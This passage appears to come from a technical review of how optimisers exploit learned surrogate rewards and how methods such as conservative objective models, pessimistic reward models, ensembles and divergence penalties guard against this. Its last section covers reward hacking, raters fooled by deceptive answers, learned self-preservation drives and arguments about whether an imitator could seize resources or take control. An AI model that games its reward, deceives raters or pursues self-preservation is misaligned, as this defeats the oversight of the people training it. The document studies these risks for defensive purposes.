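Collecting more samples from the same source raises the best score only slowly. If scores follow a normal distribution, going from a million examples to a billion raises the best score from roughly 5 standard deviations above the average to roughly 6. The objection matters least when a high score can come from recombining parts that ordinary examples already contain, and most when it depends on something that no ordinary example has.

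### Climbing in small steps

One way around the problem is to aim only slightly above the current best, score the results, and repeat. LLOME, a method from *Generalists vs. Specialists* (Chen, Stanton and colleagues, 2025), does this with a language model.

They test it on Ehrlich functions, artificial scoring rules that imitate protein design. A valid sequence must obey rules about which symbols can follow which. It also has to contain several motifs, which are sets of symbols at fixed spacings. In the simplest version, the score of a valid sequence is

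$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{c} h_i(x),$$

where $c$ is the number of motifs and $h_i(x)$ is the fraction of motif $i$ that the sequence contains. With four motifs, completing three of them and half of the fourth gives 0.5, while completing half of each gives only 0.0625. A perfect sequence scores 1. The rule takes almost no time to compute, so researchers can find the true score of any sequence, however unlike the data it is.

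LLOME starts with scored sequences from a simple evolutionary search, then repeats three steps:

1. Pair each sequence with similar ones that scored higher, and train the language model to write the better sequence when given the worse one.
2. Have the model revise the best sequences repeatedly without access to the true score, and rank the results by the probability it gives them.
3. Compute the true scores of 2,000 of the results and add them to the data.

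The model learns to generate a better sequence than the one it receives, so a developer can give it the best sequence in the data without choosing a target score.

One task used sequences of length 32, an alphabet of 32 symbols and four motifs, which gives about $10^{48}$ possible sequences. LLOME did best on this task when its training took account of the size of each improvement, and it found a perfect sequence. On a similar task with longer sequences, a specialised program with 314,000 parameters did better than LLOME, whose language model had 2.8 billion. All the methods performed about equally on the easiest tasks, which they solved quickly, and on the hardest, where they made almost no progress.

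The training pairs differed in at most 25% of their symbols, and when the model changed more than 30% of a sequence, the result was valid less than 20% of the time. The model's confidence could also mislead. Among sequences to which it gave a likelihood above 0.7, those with higher likelihoods tended to have lower true scores. Chen and colleagues suspect that this mismatch gets worse as outputs move further from the training data. The version of LLOME trained with DPO produced more invalid sequences over successive rounds, even though each round supplied new true scores.

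LLOME as a whole is an online method. An offline developer could run only the first two steps of one round and, without true scores, would not see that the most confident proposals were getting worse.

### Holding out the best examples

Without new true scores, a developer can only test extrapolation on the existing data. Holding out a random sample is little use, because its scores cover the same range as the training data. Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*, hold out the high scores instead:

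1. Choose a threshold and train the generator only on examples that score at or below it.
2. Keep the examples above the threshold as a validation set.
3. Fit a separate validation surrogate to both groups, so that it has seen high-scoring examples and the generator has not.
4. Ask the generator for the scores in the validation set, and evaluate what it produces with a validation metric.
5. Use that metric to choose among generators with different settings, and measure the true reward only at the end.

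In a real project, Beckham recommends then retraining the chosen generator on all the data before producing the final candidates.

We still need to choose a metric. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the requested scores, $\tilde x_i$ the output generated for $y_i$, and $v$ the validation surrogate.

**Reward** is the average surrogate reward of the generated outputs, $\frac{1}{K}\sum v(\tilde x_i)$, where higher is better. Beckham and colleagues average over only the $K = 128$ outputs with the highest surrogate rewards, which makes the metric especially sensitive to overrated outputs.

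**Agreement** measures whether the outputs have the scores that the developer requested:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( v(\tilde x_i) - y_i \right)^2.$$

Agreement is measured by squared error, so lower is better. In the example with five kinds of answer, suppose a generator is asked for a reward of 4 and produces an E, which has a surrogate reward of 8. The E improves the reward metric but adds (8 − 4)² = 16 to agreement.

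**Fréchet distance** compares the generated outputs with the held-out examples as groups. The validation surrogate converts each output into a list of numbers, taken from one of its internal layers. If the generated outputs have mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, and the held-out examples have $\mu_h$ and $\Sigma_h$, the usual formula for the squared distance is

$$\|\mu_g - \mu_h\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left( \Sigma_g + \Sigma_h - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_h)^{1/2} \right).$$

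For a single number, this distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, and lower is better. It doesn't use the surrogate's predicted reward, so overrating an output doesn't directly lower the distance. But an output that was truly better than the held-out examples could also increase the distance, because it differs from them.

Two further metrics were the generator's training loss on the held-out examples and a measure that combines output quality with coverage of those examples.

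### Which metric to trust

Beckham and colleagues trained many diffusion models with different settings on four Design-Bench tasks. Two tasks involved designing a robot's body, one choosing the parameters of a robot's controller, and one finding superconducting materials. They calculated how each metric correlated with the true reward across the models. They used classifier-free guidance on all four tasks and guidance from a separate classifier on three, which gave seven comparisons.

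Agreement had the strongest correlation in three comparisons, Fréchet distance in two, and the reward metric and the training loss in one each. The training loss had the strongest correlation on the controller task, where none of the metrics worked well and the generator had only 1,600 training examples of 5,126 numbers each.

The order is plausible because agreement penalises suspiciously high predictions, but seven comparisons are weak evidence for it. If the five metrics were equally good and each comparison picked a winner at random, the chance of some metric winning at least three times would be more than two thirds.

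In his 2025 essay, Beckham criticises his own study for measuring these correlations on the same data it used to select the best metric, which makes the result look better than it is. He says he should have tested the chosen metrics on other tasks.

The experiments also give some evidence about extrapolation. With classifier-free guidance, the best candidates' average score was higher than the best training score on three of the four tasks. On a scale where the best example in the full dataset scores 1, the best training example for one of the robot bodies scored 0.565 and the best generated design averaged 0.954. This average did not exceed 1 on any task, so the generators reached well into the held-out range but, on average, not beyond it. For superconductors, even this result depends on a learned judge.

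### A proposal for language models

Beckham and colleagues tested only designs made of continuous numbers, and they caution that their ranking of metrics may not hold for discrete data such as text. The following adaptation of the protocol to language models is an untested proposal.

Developers would start with several human-scored answers to each prompt and set a score threshold for each one. They would train the generator on the answers below the threshold and fit the validation surrogate to all the answers. If the method also steers with a surrogate reward, the two surrogates should start from different pretrained models, so that they are less likely to share mistakes. The developers would then request high scores from the generator and calculate agreement and Fréchet distance.

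To find out which metric to trust, developers could have people score a few hundred outputs from generators with different settings. They could select the metric that best tracks these scores on some tasks, then test it on others, which would avoid the flaw that Beckham identified. Collecting new scores would not be strictly offline, but developers could do it once and reuse what they learned about the metrics in later projects.

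A model pretrained on much of the internet has seen good writing even if the best answers are held out, so it may pass the test with little help from what it learned from the scores. This matters more if the developer wants to find out whether the model can exceed everything it has seen than if they only want good answers.

A more basic problem is that the protocol tests one extrapolation and the developer then relies on another. Suppose the dataset also includes 100-word summaries, which scored 7. A generator trained only on scores up to 6 could follow the trend and pass the test. If the developer then retrained it on all the data and asked for a score of 8, it might return an empty summary.

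### Benchmarks with a learned judge

Researchers face a similar problem when they compare methods. Kim and colleagues point out that artificial test functions give exact scores easily but can be too smooth and simple, whereas changing one amino acid in a real protein may abruptly alter its properties. Realistic biological tasks usually have no exact scoring function, so benchmarks often score designs with a neural network trained on the available measurements, which is another surrogate that an optimiser can exploit.

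Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident Oracles*, tested 12 design methods with such judges. One task was to design brighter green fluorescent proteins, and the other was to design 50-letter stretches of DNA that increase protein production. They trained the same type of judge five times, changing only the random seed. On the fluorescent protein task, three different methods came first, depending on the seed.

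Changing the type of judge had larger effects. The two methods ranked first and second by one protein judge came tenth and last under the two others. Researchers often train their own judges, partly because Design-Bench provides the code for some judges but not the trained networks, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

On the DNA task, one method, BootGen, came first under all five judges, but fewer than 30% of its sequences passed a check by Surana and colleagues. They measured simple properties, such as the proportions of the four letters and the length of repeated runs, and accepted a sequence if each property fell within the middle 99% of the real data. The judge gave scores of 0.78 and 0.86 to sequences made entirely of A or entirely of T, although the best real sequence in the data scored 0.73. Retraining a judge on the same data may reproduce the same mistake, so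 agreement among the five judges didn't show that BootGen's designs were good.

The checks don't catch everything. On the protein task, over 85% of sequences passed for most methods, but which method scored best still depended on the judge.

Another experiment used eight-letter DNA sequences, all 65,536 of which have been measured in the laboratory. Surana and colleagues trained a judge on 1% of them and compared its predictions with the measurements for the rest. Its errors were large for the worst sequences and for the best, which are the ones a designer is looking for.

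A language benchmark scored by a reward model or a chatbot has the same weakness. If the judge overrates confident answers, a method that produces more of them will rank higher, and researchers who tune their methods against the benchmark will favour such answers without noticing. The risk is greater when the judge and the surrogate used in training were trained on similar preference data, because outputs that one overrates are then likely to be overrated by the other. Using several judges trained on different data would help, as would simple checks for padding or repetition, but neither replaces human evaluation of a random sample of the final outputs.

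## Making the surrogate reward conservative

Conservative methods try to prevent bad outputs by changing either the surrogate or the search, whereas human evaluation catches them after the optimiser has produced them. Most of these conservative methods began in offline design and now have a counterpart for language models.

### Conservative objective models

Trabucco and colleagues train the surrogate against the same kind of search that will later exploit it. Training a conservative objective model (COM) repeats four steps:

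1. Take a design from the dataset and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. The search tends to end at a design that the surrogate overrates.
2. Lower the surrogate's prediction for that design.
3. Raise its predictions for designs in the dataset, so that it doesn't become pessimistic about everything.
4. Keep fitting the measured scores.

If $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mu$ is the distribution of designs where the searches end, training minimises

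$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\hat f(x)]\right).$$

A simplified case shows what $\alpha$ does. Suppose the surrogate could set its prediction for each design independently. Let $d(x)$ be a design's share of the dataset and $m(x)$ its share of the search results. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

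$$\hat f(x) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{m(x)}{d(x)} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the prediction for a design that appears five times as often in the searches as in the data falls by 0.4, and the prediction for a design that the searches never reach rises by 0.1. If a design is missing from the data, $d(x)$ is zero and nothing stops its prediction from falling. In a real network, predictions for similar designs move together, which limits the fall.

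If $\alpha$ is too small, the surrogate still overestimates the scores of designs outside the data, and if it is too large, the optimiser never moves beyond the data. The right value depends on the scale of the scores, so Trabucco and colleagues normalise the scores and set a limit $\tau$ on the gap between the two average predictions. Training then adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the gap within this limit. They used $\tau = 0.5$ for all continuous tasks and $\tau = 2$ for all discrete ones.

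The final search starts from the best design in the dataset and stops after 50 steps, the same number as in training, because training did not correct the surrogate beyond that distance.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the average prediction for designs the search finds is no higher than their average true score. The surrogate may still overrate a particular design, including the one a developer picks. The proof assumes that the true score changes at a limited rate as the design changes, and that the surrogate can change considerably faster. It also assumes that random noise in the search gives every design some chance of turning up, and that the network behaves like a standard simplified model of very wide networks. The first assumption is demanding for proteins and text, where changing one symbol can ruin the whole. Starting the final search from the best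 design also adds an offset to the bound, which grows with the distance from the designs found in training.

COMs came first, or within one standard deviation of first, on four of seven Design-Bench tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on the best one. Averaged across tasks, COMs scored 0.985. Gradient ascent on the average of several surrogates was second with 0.852, and gradient ascent on a single surrogate scored 0.750. About half of COMs' lead over the second-placed method came from one task, the robot controller.

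The median design is a better guide to what a chatbot's users would receive. On this measure, COMs averaged 0.590, only just ahead of model inversion networks at 0.574. On three of the four continuous tasks, the median design was worse than the best one already in the data.

The clearest benefit of COMs was stability. The true score stayed high as optimisation ran for longer, whereas with plain gradient ascent it rose and then fell. Kim and colleagues note that the number of steps is hard to choose without the true function, so it is useful to have a method that still works when that number is poorly chosen.

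### The surrogate as a model of the data

Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, give another interpretation of the penalty. An energy-based model defines a probability distribution through a function $E(x)$, called the energy:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}.$$

Contrastive divergence is a standard way to train such a model. It lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples found by a short random search starting from those examples. If $E(x) = -\hat f(x)$, this is almost exactly the COM penalty. The surrogate therefore has to both predict a design's score and indicate how typical the design is of the data, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

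These two jobs conflict when a design is common but mediocre, because $\hat f$ should be high for a typical design and low for a poor one. Beckham and Pal show this on a toy task in which valid designs lie on a spiral and the reward is highest at the centre, which is not on the spiral. Even after they added noise to the search so that it sampled properly, they struggled to find an $\alpha$ that gave points both near the centre and on the spiral.

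Beckham and Pal then trained two separate networks, one for the density $p(x)$ and one for the score $\hat f(x)$, and sampled from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,e^{w \hat f(x)}$. This distribution is an exponential tilt of $p(x)$ with temperature $1/w$, which is the optimum of the RLHF objective. With modest values of $w$, the samples moved towards the centre and stayed on the spiral. RLHF has this separation from the start, because the language model already supplies a good $p(x)$. But the score network is an ordinary surrogate, and sampling with a large $w$ can still exploit its errors.

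### A pessimistic reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply much the same idea as COMs to language models. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it. For each prompt, the software samples $n$ answers from a base model and finds the one with the highest reward. Training lowers that answer's reward relative to the reward of a reference model's answer, while still fitting the human comparisons:

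$$\min_r\; \mathbb{E}[r(\text{best of } n)] - \mathbb{E}[r(\text{reference answer})] + w\,L(r),$$

where $L(r)$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $w$ sets how closely the reward model must keep fitting the data. The first two terms form a difference because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

COMs find overrated designs by gradient ascent, while PET finds overrated answers by best-of-$n$ sampling. PET doesn't need to train a second model as the attacker, because the answer with the highest reward is by definition the strongest attack on the reward model among the $n$ samples.

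On a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries, best-of-n beat the human summary 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. Xu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning against the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The resulting model moved far from the reference model and still performed well, so distance from it is not harmful in itself.

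Best-of-n with the PET reward is guaranteed to do about as well as best-of-n with any other reward, provided the dataset covers the answers that the other reward would select. Training can also correct only the errors that appear among the samples. An overrated answer as rare as E in the five-answer example seldom appears there, but reinforcement learning without a KL penalty may later make such an answer common.

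### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble is a group of surrogates fitted to the same task. If they disagree about an output, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement can serve as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine $k$ reward models $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

- The mean, $\bar R$.
- The worst case, $\min_i R_i$.
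- The mean minus a penalty for disagreement, $\bar R - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_k)$.

Suppose four models give an answer a reward of 3 and the fifth gives it 8. The mean and variance are both 4, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalised reward is 2. If all five models give another answer 3.5, the mean favours the first answer and the other two rules favour the second.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' experimental design, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and a language model of 1.4 billion. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With surrogates of 44 million parameters, ensembles of five improved the final gold reward of best-of-n over the average single surrogate by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and penalised rewards showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500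 samples, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did noticeably lower the gold reward.

The five models shared the same training data and pretrained network, and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. Their rewards are likely to differ where errors come from this randomness, but a misleading pattern in the data will probably cause the same error in all five. If all five have learned that longer is always better, a 5,000-word answer will get five high rewards and almost no penalty. Taking the minimum of the five rewards doesn't help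 either, because all of them are too high.

Giving each model in an ensemble different data or a different pretrained network should make the models' errors less alike, but Coste and colleagues trained every model on the full dataset because training on less data makes each one worse. Ensembles also take extra memory and computation, though Coste and colleagues argue that fine-tuning several copies of a small model takes much less computation than pretraining a larger one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid the extra memory and computation by estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model.

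### Detecting departure from the data

A critic is a separate network that learns to tell the optimiser's proposals from the designs in the dataset. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, train a critic $c$ to give the dataset high values and the proposals low ones. They limit how fast its output can change, so that it measures how far the proposals have moved from the data. The optimiser then maximises

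$$\hat f(x) - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}}[c(x')] - c(x)\right).$$

The aim is to find the design with the highest predicted score among those that look at least as typical as the average example. Yao and colleagues recalculate $\lambda$ during the search by comparing 200 possible strengths.

One of the eight tasks was to design a molecule that repels water and has few rings. Only 6.7% of the molecules in the data had a ring, and the surrogate was much less accurate on these ringed molecules. Without a critic, the optimiser produced a molecule with two rings, which scored poorly. Adding a critic led it to produce a long chain with no rings, which scored 22.1, compared with 11.3 for the best molecule in the data. This was a favourable run, as scores on this task varied enormously between random seeds.

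When each method could propose only one design, the critic combined with Bayesian optimisation had the best average rank of the 16 methods, 3.8, followed by COMs at 5.5. Yao and colleagues also tried keeping $\lambda$ constant, and no single value was best on all the tasks. Adjusting $\lambda$ automatically helps, but the developer still has to decide how typical a design must be.

Kim and colleagues describe a simpler use of the same idea, which is to train a classifier to separate proposals from data and stop the search once the classifier can easily tell them apart.

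For language models, the KL penalty already does much of this work. Suppose that a perfect classifier sees equal numbers of answers from the steered model $\pi$ and the reference model $p$. The log-odds it assigns to $x$ coming from the steered model are

$$\log \frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)},$$

which is the quantity that KL divergence averages. Both models report their probabilities, so there is no need to train a classifier. A critic could still be useful if other models wrote the answers in the preference data, since an answer can then be typical of the reference model and unlike anything the reward model has seen.

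### Reweighting the old data

Another approach is to make the surrogate more accurate in the region the optimiser is currently searching. Autofocusing, a method from protein design, retrains the surrogate with each example weighted by its probability under the current search model divided by its probability under the original data distribution. In Trabucco and colleagues' comparison, the base method's average score changed little when autofocusing was added, from 0.699 to 0.687.

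Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do the same for reward models. If the starting model $p$ wrote both answers in a pair, and the model in training is now $\pi$, the pair's weight is

$$\frac{\pi(x_1)\,\pi(x_2)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)}.$$

A pair in which one answer has become three times as likely and the other twice as likely counts six times in the loss. With enough data, minimising this weighted loss gives the reward model that best predicts preferences on the current model's answers, without any new labels. The weighting matters only if the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. A small network may be unable to fit both the old answers and the new ones accurately, and the weights favour accuracy on the new ones.

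Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent model instead of the starting model, reasoning that the new reward model should be accurate there. They used a gold reward model to judge win rates against reference summaries on the summarisation task. In one run, their method's win rate was 71.7%, compared with 59.6% for standard reinforcement learning. Over three random seeds, the averages were 73.6% and 62.9%.

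Most of this gain may have little to do with the weights. Changing only the KL penalty, with the original reward model, raised the win rate in the single run to 67.5%. The weights were also almost equal, because the raw ratios for long texts can be enormous and Ackermann and colleagues shrank them by raising each to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014. In another test, powers of 0.001 and 0.01 both gave a win rate of 74.3%, while 0.003 gave 70.0%, so differences of a few points could be chance.

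Reweighting also can't help if the steered model has started to write a kind of answer that appears nowhere in the data, because there are no examples to give more weight to.

### Limits on the search

The methods so far mostly change the surrogate. A penalty on the search leaves the surrogate unchanged and limits how far the search can steer the model towards high surrogate scores. The KL penalty fails under the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied because it averages the logarithm of $\pi(x)/p(x)$, which grows slowly. In the earlier example, making a one-in-a-million output a thousand times as likely increased the KL divergence by only 0.006.

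Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}\right] - 1.$$

The same change now costs about 1. To see why this helps, let $e(x)$ be the surrogate reward minus the true reward, and let $\varepsilon$ be the square root of the average of $e(x)^2$ over the reference model's outputs. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[e(x)] \le \varepsilon \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, p)}.$$

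Limiting chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much of the surrogate reward can come from errors. The bound requires $\varepsilon$ to be finite, which holds for many heavy-tailed errors that the KL penalty fails to control, but not for those with the heaviest tails.

The optimum also has a different shape. If training maximises the average surrogate reward minus $\frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,p)$, the best distribution is

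$$\pi(x) = p(x)\,\frac{\max\{0,\; r(x) - t\}}{\beta},$$

where the cut-off $t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Probability now rises with the reward in a straight line instead of exponentially. In the example with five kinds of answer, where E is worthless but has a surrogate reward of 8, the results are:

| $\beta$ | Probability of E | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 2.47 |
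| 0.1 | 0.5% | 3.26 |
| 0.02 | 2.5% | 3.90 |
| 0.001 | 40% | 2.39 |

The chi-squared penalty does much better than exponential tilting, whose best average was about 2.47, but it too produces mostly E if $\beta$ is small enough.

**Pessimistic selection** uses the error bound directly. It chooses the distribution with the highest guaranteed true reward, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \varepsilon\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, p)}.$$

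The bound applies both to the chosen distribution and to any other distribution $\pi^*$, so the chosen distribution's true reward is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ lower than that of $\pi^*$, where $C = 1 + \chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, p)$. The number $C$ measures coverage. It is small if the reference model already writes the outputs that $\pi^*$ favours, and very large if it hardly ever does, in which case the guarantee is weak.

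In the example, only E has an error, so $\varepsilon = \sqrt{0.0001 \times 8^2} = 0.08$. Requiring a surrogate reward of at least 4 makes the accepted answers 50 times as likely, so $C = 50$, and the average true reward is 3.98. Pessimistic selection must therefore achieve at least $3.98 - 1.13 = 2.85$, and it achieves about 3.82.

This depends on knowing $\varepsilon$. If the developer believed it was 0.03, pessimistic selection would return E every time. An evaluation of 300 ordinary answers would contain no E 97% of the time, which would suggest that $\varepsilon$ is zero.

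Coverage also limits reweighting. By a standard approximation, $N$ examples with weights $\pi(x)/p(x)$ carry about as much information as $N/(1 + \chi^2)$ unweighted ones. With $1 + \chi^2 = 50$, a dataset of 46,000 examples is equivalent to about 920 unweighted examples.

### Choosing how hard to select

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a way to choose the strength of best-of-n and related methods. Replace each surrogate reward by its rank $u$ among the reference model's outputs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n then draws $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, whatever the original rewards were. If $g(u)$ is the average true reward of outputs at rank $u$, the average true reward of best-of-n is

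$$\int_0^1 g(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

If the true reward equals the rank, except that the top 1% of outputs are worthless, a single sample averages 0.49. Choosing the highest-ranked output from several samples raises the average to a peak of 0.81 with 9 or 10 samples, but the average falls to 0.36 with 100.

The paper proves that as $n$ increases, this average changes direction at most once. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the curve from a sample of outputs with both surrogate and true rewards, then finds where the curve's slope is zero.

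HedgeTune also works for two gentler methods. Soft best-of-n picks among the $n$ samples at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, so $\lambda = 0$ ignores the reward and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $m$, adds 1, and takes the best of that many samples. The chance that every sample ranks below $u$ is $u e^{m(u-1)}$, and differentiating gives the density

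$$(1 + m u)\,e^{m(u - 1)}.$$

This is very close to exponential tilting of the ranks. At equal average rank, the two KL divergences differ by at most 0.007. Because the tilting applies to ranks, no output becomes more than $m + 1$ times as likely, however badly the surrogate overrates it.

A synthetic test in the paper used 60,000 answers to one prompt, with the relation between surrogate and true reward reversed for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In tests with learned surrogates, some were so poor that ignoring them worked best.

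HedgeTune needs true rewards for calibration, so it isn't strictly offline. The paper suggests substituting a language model judge or a larger reward model, but either would be another surrogate. The calibration sample must also include enough highly ranked outputs. If a calibration set of 300 answers contained no E, the estimated true reward would rise with every increase in $n$.

### Label error and the choice of strength

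These methods mainly reduce extrapolation error, and some also reduce chance error, but they do not correct label error. If raters often reward confident falsehoods, COM training does not single out those answers for lower scores, and the members of an ensemble learn the same preference, so their scores agree. A critic classifies such answers as typical, and reweighting repeats the raters' mistake. HedgeTune can reveal label error if more careful raters score the calibration set, but not if the original raters do.

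Each method also has at least one setting that is hard to choose without the true reward. Coste and colleagues, for example, used the final gold reward to select the KL penalty for their main comparison, and chose $\lambda = 0.5$ because it worked best. The worst-case rule has no $\lambda$, but it still needed a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A developer with only old human comparisons could not choose settings this way, and so may see smaller gains than those published.

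Beckham and colleagues propose holding out the best examples as one way to choose a setting from existing data. But Kim and colleagues point out that the method may then have to train without some of the best designs.

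## Can a surrogate reward guide optimisation safely?

Instead of tuning a conservative method, developers could follow a simpler rule and use conditional generation to ask only for scores that ordinary outputs already reach. The argument that this is safe has four premises:

1. Harmful outputs are rare in the reference distribution.
2. The trained model accurately reproduces the distribution of outputs that have the requested score.
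3. The requested score is high, but outputs in the data reach it regularly.
4. Within that range, the surrogate reward tracks the true reward.

If all four premises hold, outputs improve and harm stays bounded. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and a developer conditions on a score that a tenth of answers reach. Conditioning makes no answer more than ten times as likely, so at most one answer in 10,000 is seriously harmful. This limit depends only on the first three premises, so it holds even if the surrogate is bad, but the improvement also depends on the fourth.

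Sam Marks argued much of this in 2022, in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. He considers agents that learn from recordings of people doing a task, then act as a high-scoring person would. Such an agent can't do damage by experimenting during training, because it trains on recordings. It also picks up values that the score leaves out. If the people in the recordings never knock over vases, the agent probably won't either, even if the score doesn't penalise breaking them. Novel behaviour, including deception and reward hacking, should be rare. Marks presents these points as sketches and says he isn't very confident in all of them.

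Other alignment researchers argue that RLHF optimises for the highest score available, even if that means exploiting raters' biases. They expect conditioning a model on a score that people regularly earn to exploit those biases less. Some supporters of labelling behaviour during pretraining want to stop using reinforcement learning for alignment. They argue that reinforcement learning drives a model to find its rater's mistakes, whereas next-token training does not, and that if 99% of the training examples are good, roughly 99% of the outputs should be too.

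Kim and colleagues warn about reward hacking in systems more intelligent than people, citing a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and others. Bengio is also an author of the review. The four premises answer this warning only if they hold for very capable models as well as today's chatbots.

### Harm in the reference distribution

People lie, threaten and manipulate in writing, and a model that imitates their text learns to do the same. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that pretraining on human text may teach a model human drives such as self-preservation.

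Conditioning on a "good" label excludes behaviour that raters recognise as bad. But a lie that fools the rater gets a high score, so successful deception is concentrated among the high-scoring answers that the developer asks for. If 1% of answers deceive the rater and all of them score in the top tenth, a model conditioned on the top tenth deceives the rater 10% of the time. The limit on harm allows this tenfold increase.

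A very capable model might also behave unlike anyone in its data. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly, whereas training favours accurate imitation. One objection is that nobody has ever had the chance to take total control, so the data contain little evidence about what people would do with it.

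Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous. One argument is that good prediction requires deciding what to think about, and a part of the model might make those decisions with the goal of predicting accurately, then seize control of the world's resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation that ends when the prediction comes out. A model of the world in which its choices have no further effects explains all its experience and is much simpler than one in which they affect the outside world, so it would have no reason to consider seizing resources.

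This reply seems strong against that story, but it concerns only extinction and pure imitation, and a model could lie to its users even if the reply is right. Marks concedes that generative modelling leaves open many worries about models that develop hidden goals. Developers also now use reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and if the reference model was trained this way, human text is no longer a reliable guide to what the model does. Developers would then have to measure how rare harm is.

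### Errors in the trained model

The limit on harm applies to the exact conditional distribution, which a trained model only approximates. Rare harm, like errors about very rare scores, hardly affects the training loss. If a model follows the correct distribution 99% of the time and otherwise writes something harmful, its loss is at most $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$ higher per answer. For answers of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.00001 per token, which is too small to notice.

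*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how reinforcement learning can exploit this gap. In a new situation, a sensible imitator lacks the evidence to rule out everything that the people it imitates would never do. In the paper's simplest example, trusted people never take a certain action, the imitator takes it with a tiny probability, and the steered model copies the imitator exactly. The steered model then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

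Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about an ideal imitator that predicts using every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on simpler ones. Once something unprecedented happens, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward at a limited KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the unprecedented event. It doesn't depend on how safely the people being imitated behaved, and more training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. When they fine-tuned a real language model with a KL penalty, the result was bad but not catastrophic.

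Conditioning on a score that the imitator reaches fairly often is much safer here than optimising under a KL limit, provided the sampling is exact. If the imitator gives a forbidden action a probability of one in a million, a KL allowance of $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats is enough for an optimiser to make that action certain. Conditioning on a score in the top tenth of the imitator's samples raises the probability to at most one in 100,000.

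Small errors also add up over long tasks. If a model has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, it makes at least one in about 63% of 1,000-step tasks. A mistake can also lead to situations that the data don't cover, where the model is likely to make more mistakes. If one mistake spoils every step after it, the expected number of spoiled steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length, from about 0.05 in a 10-step task to about 5 in a 100-step task.

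*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) reduces the growth of error with task length when a model imitates human drivers. It uses a safety layer that replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Adding the layer only after training can make the imitation error grow with the square of the task's length, whereas training the model with the layer limits the growth to be proportional to the length. The method requires a way to work out which actions are safe, such as checking that the car could still carry out an emergency manoeuvre, and there is no comparable test for the next sentence of a business plan.

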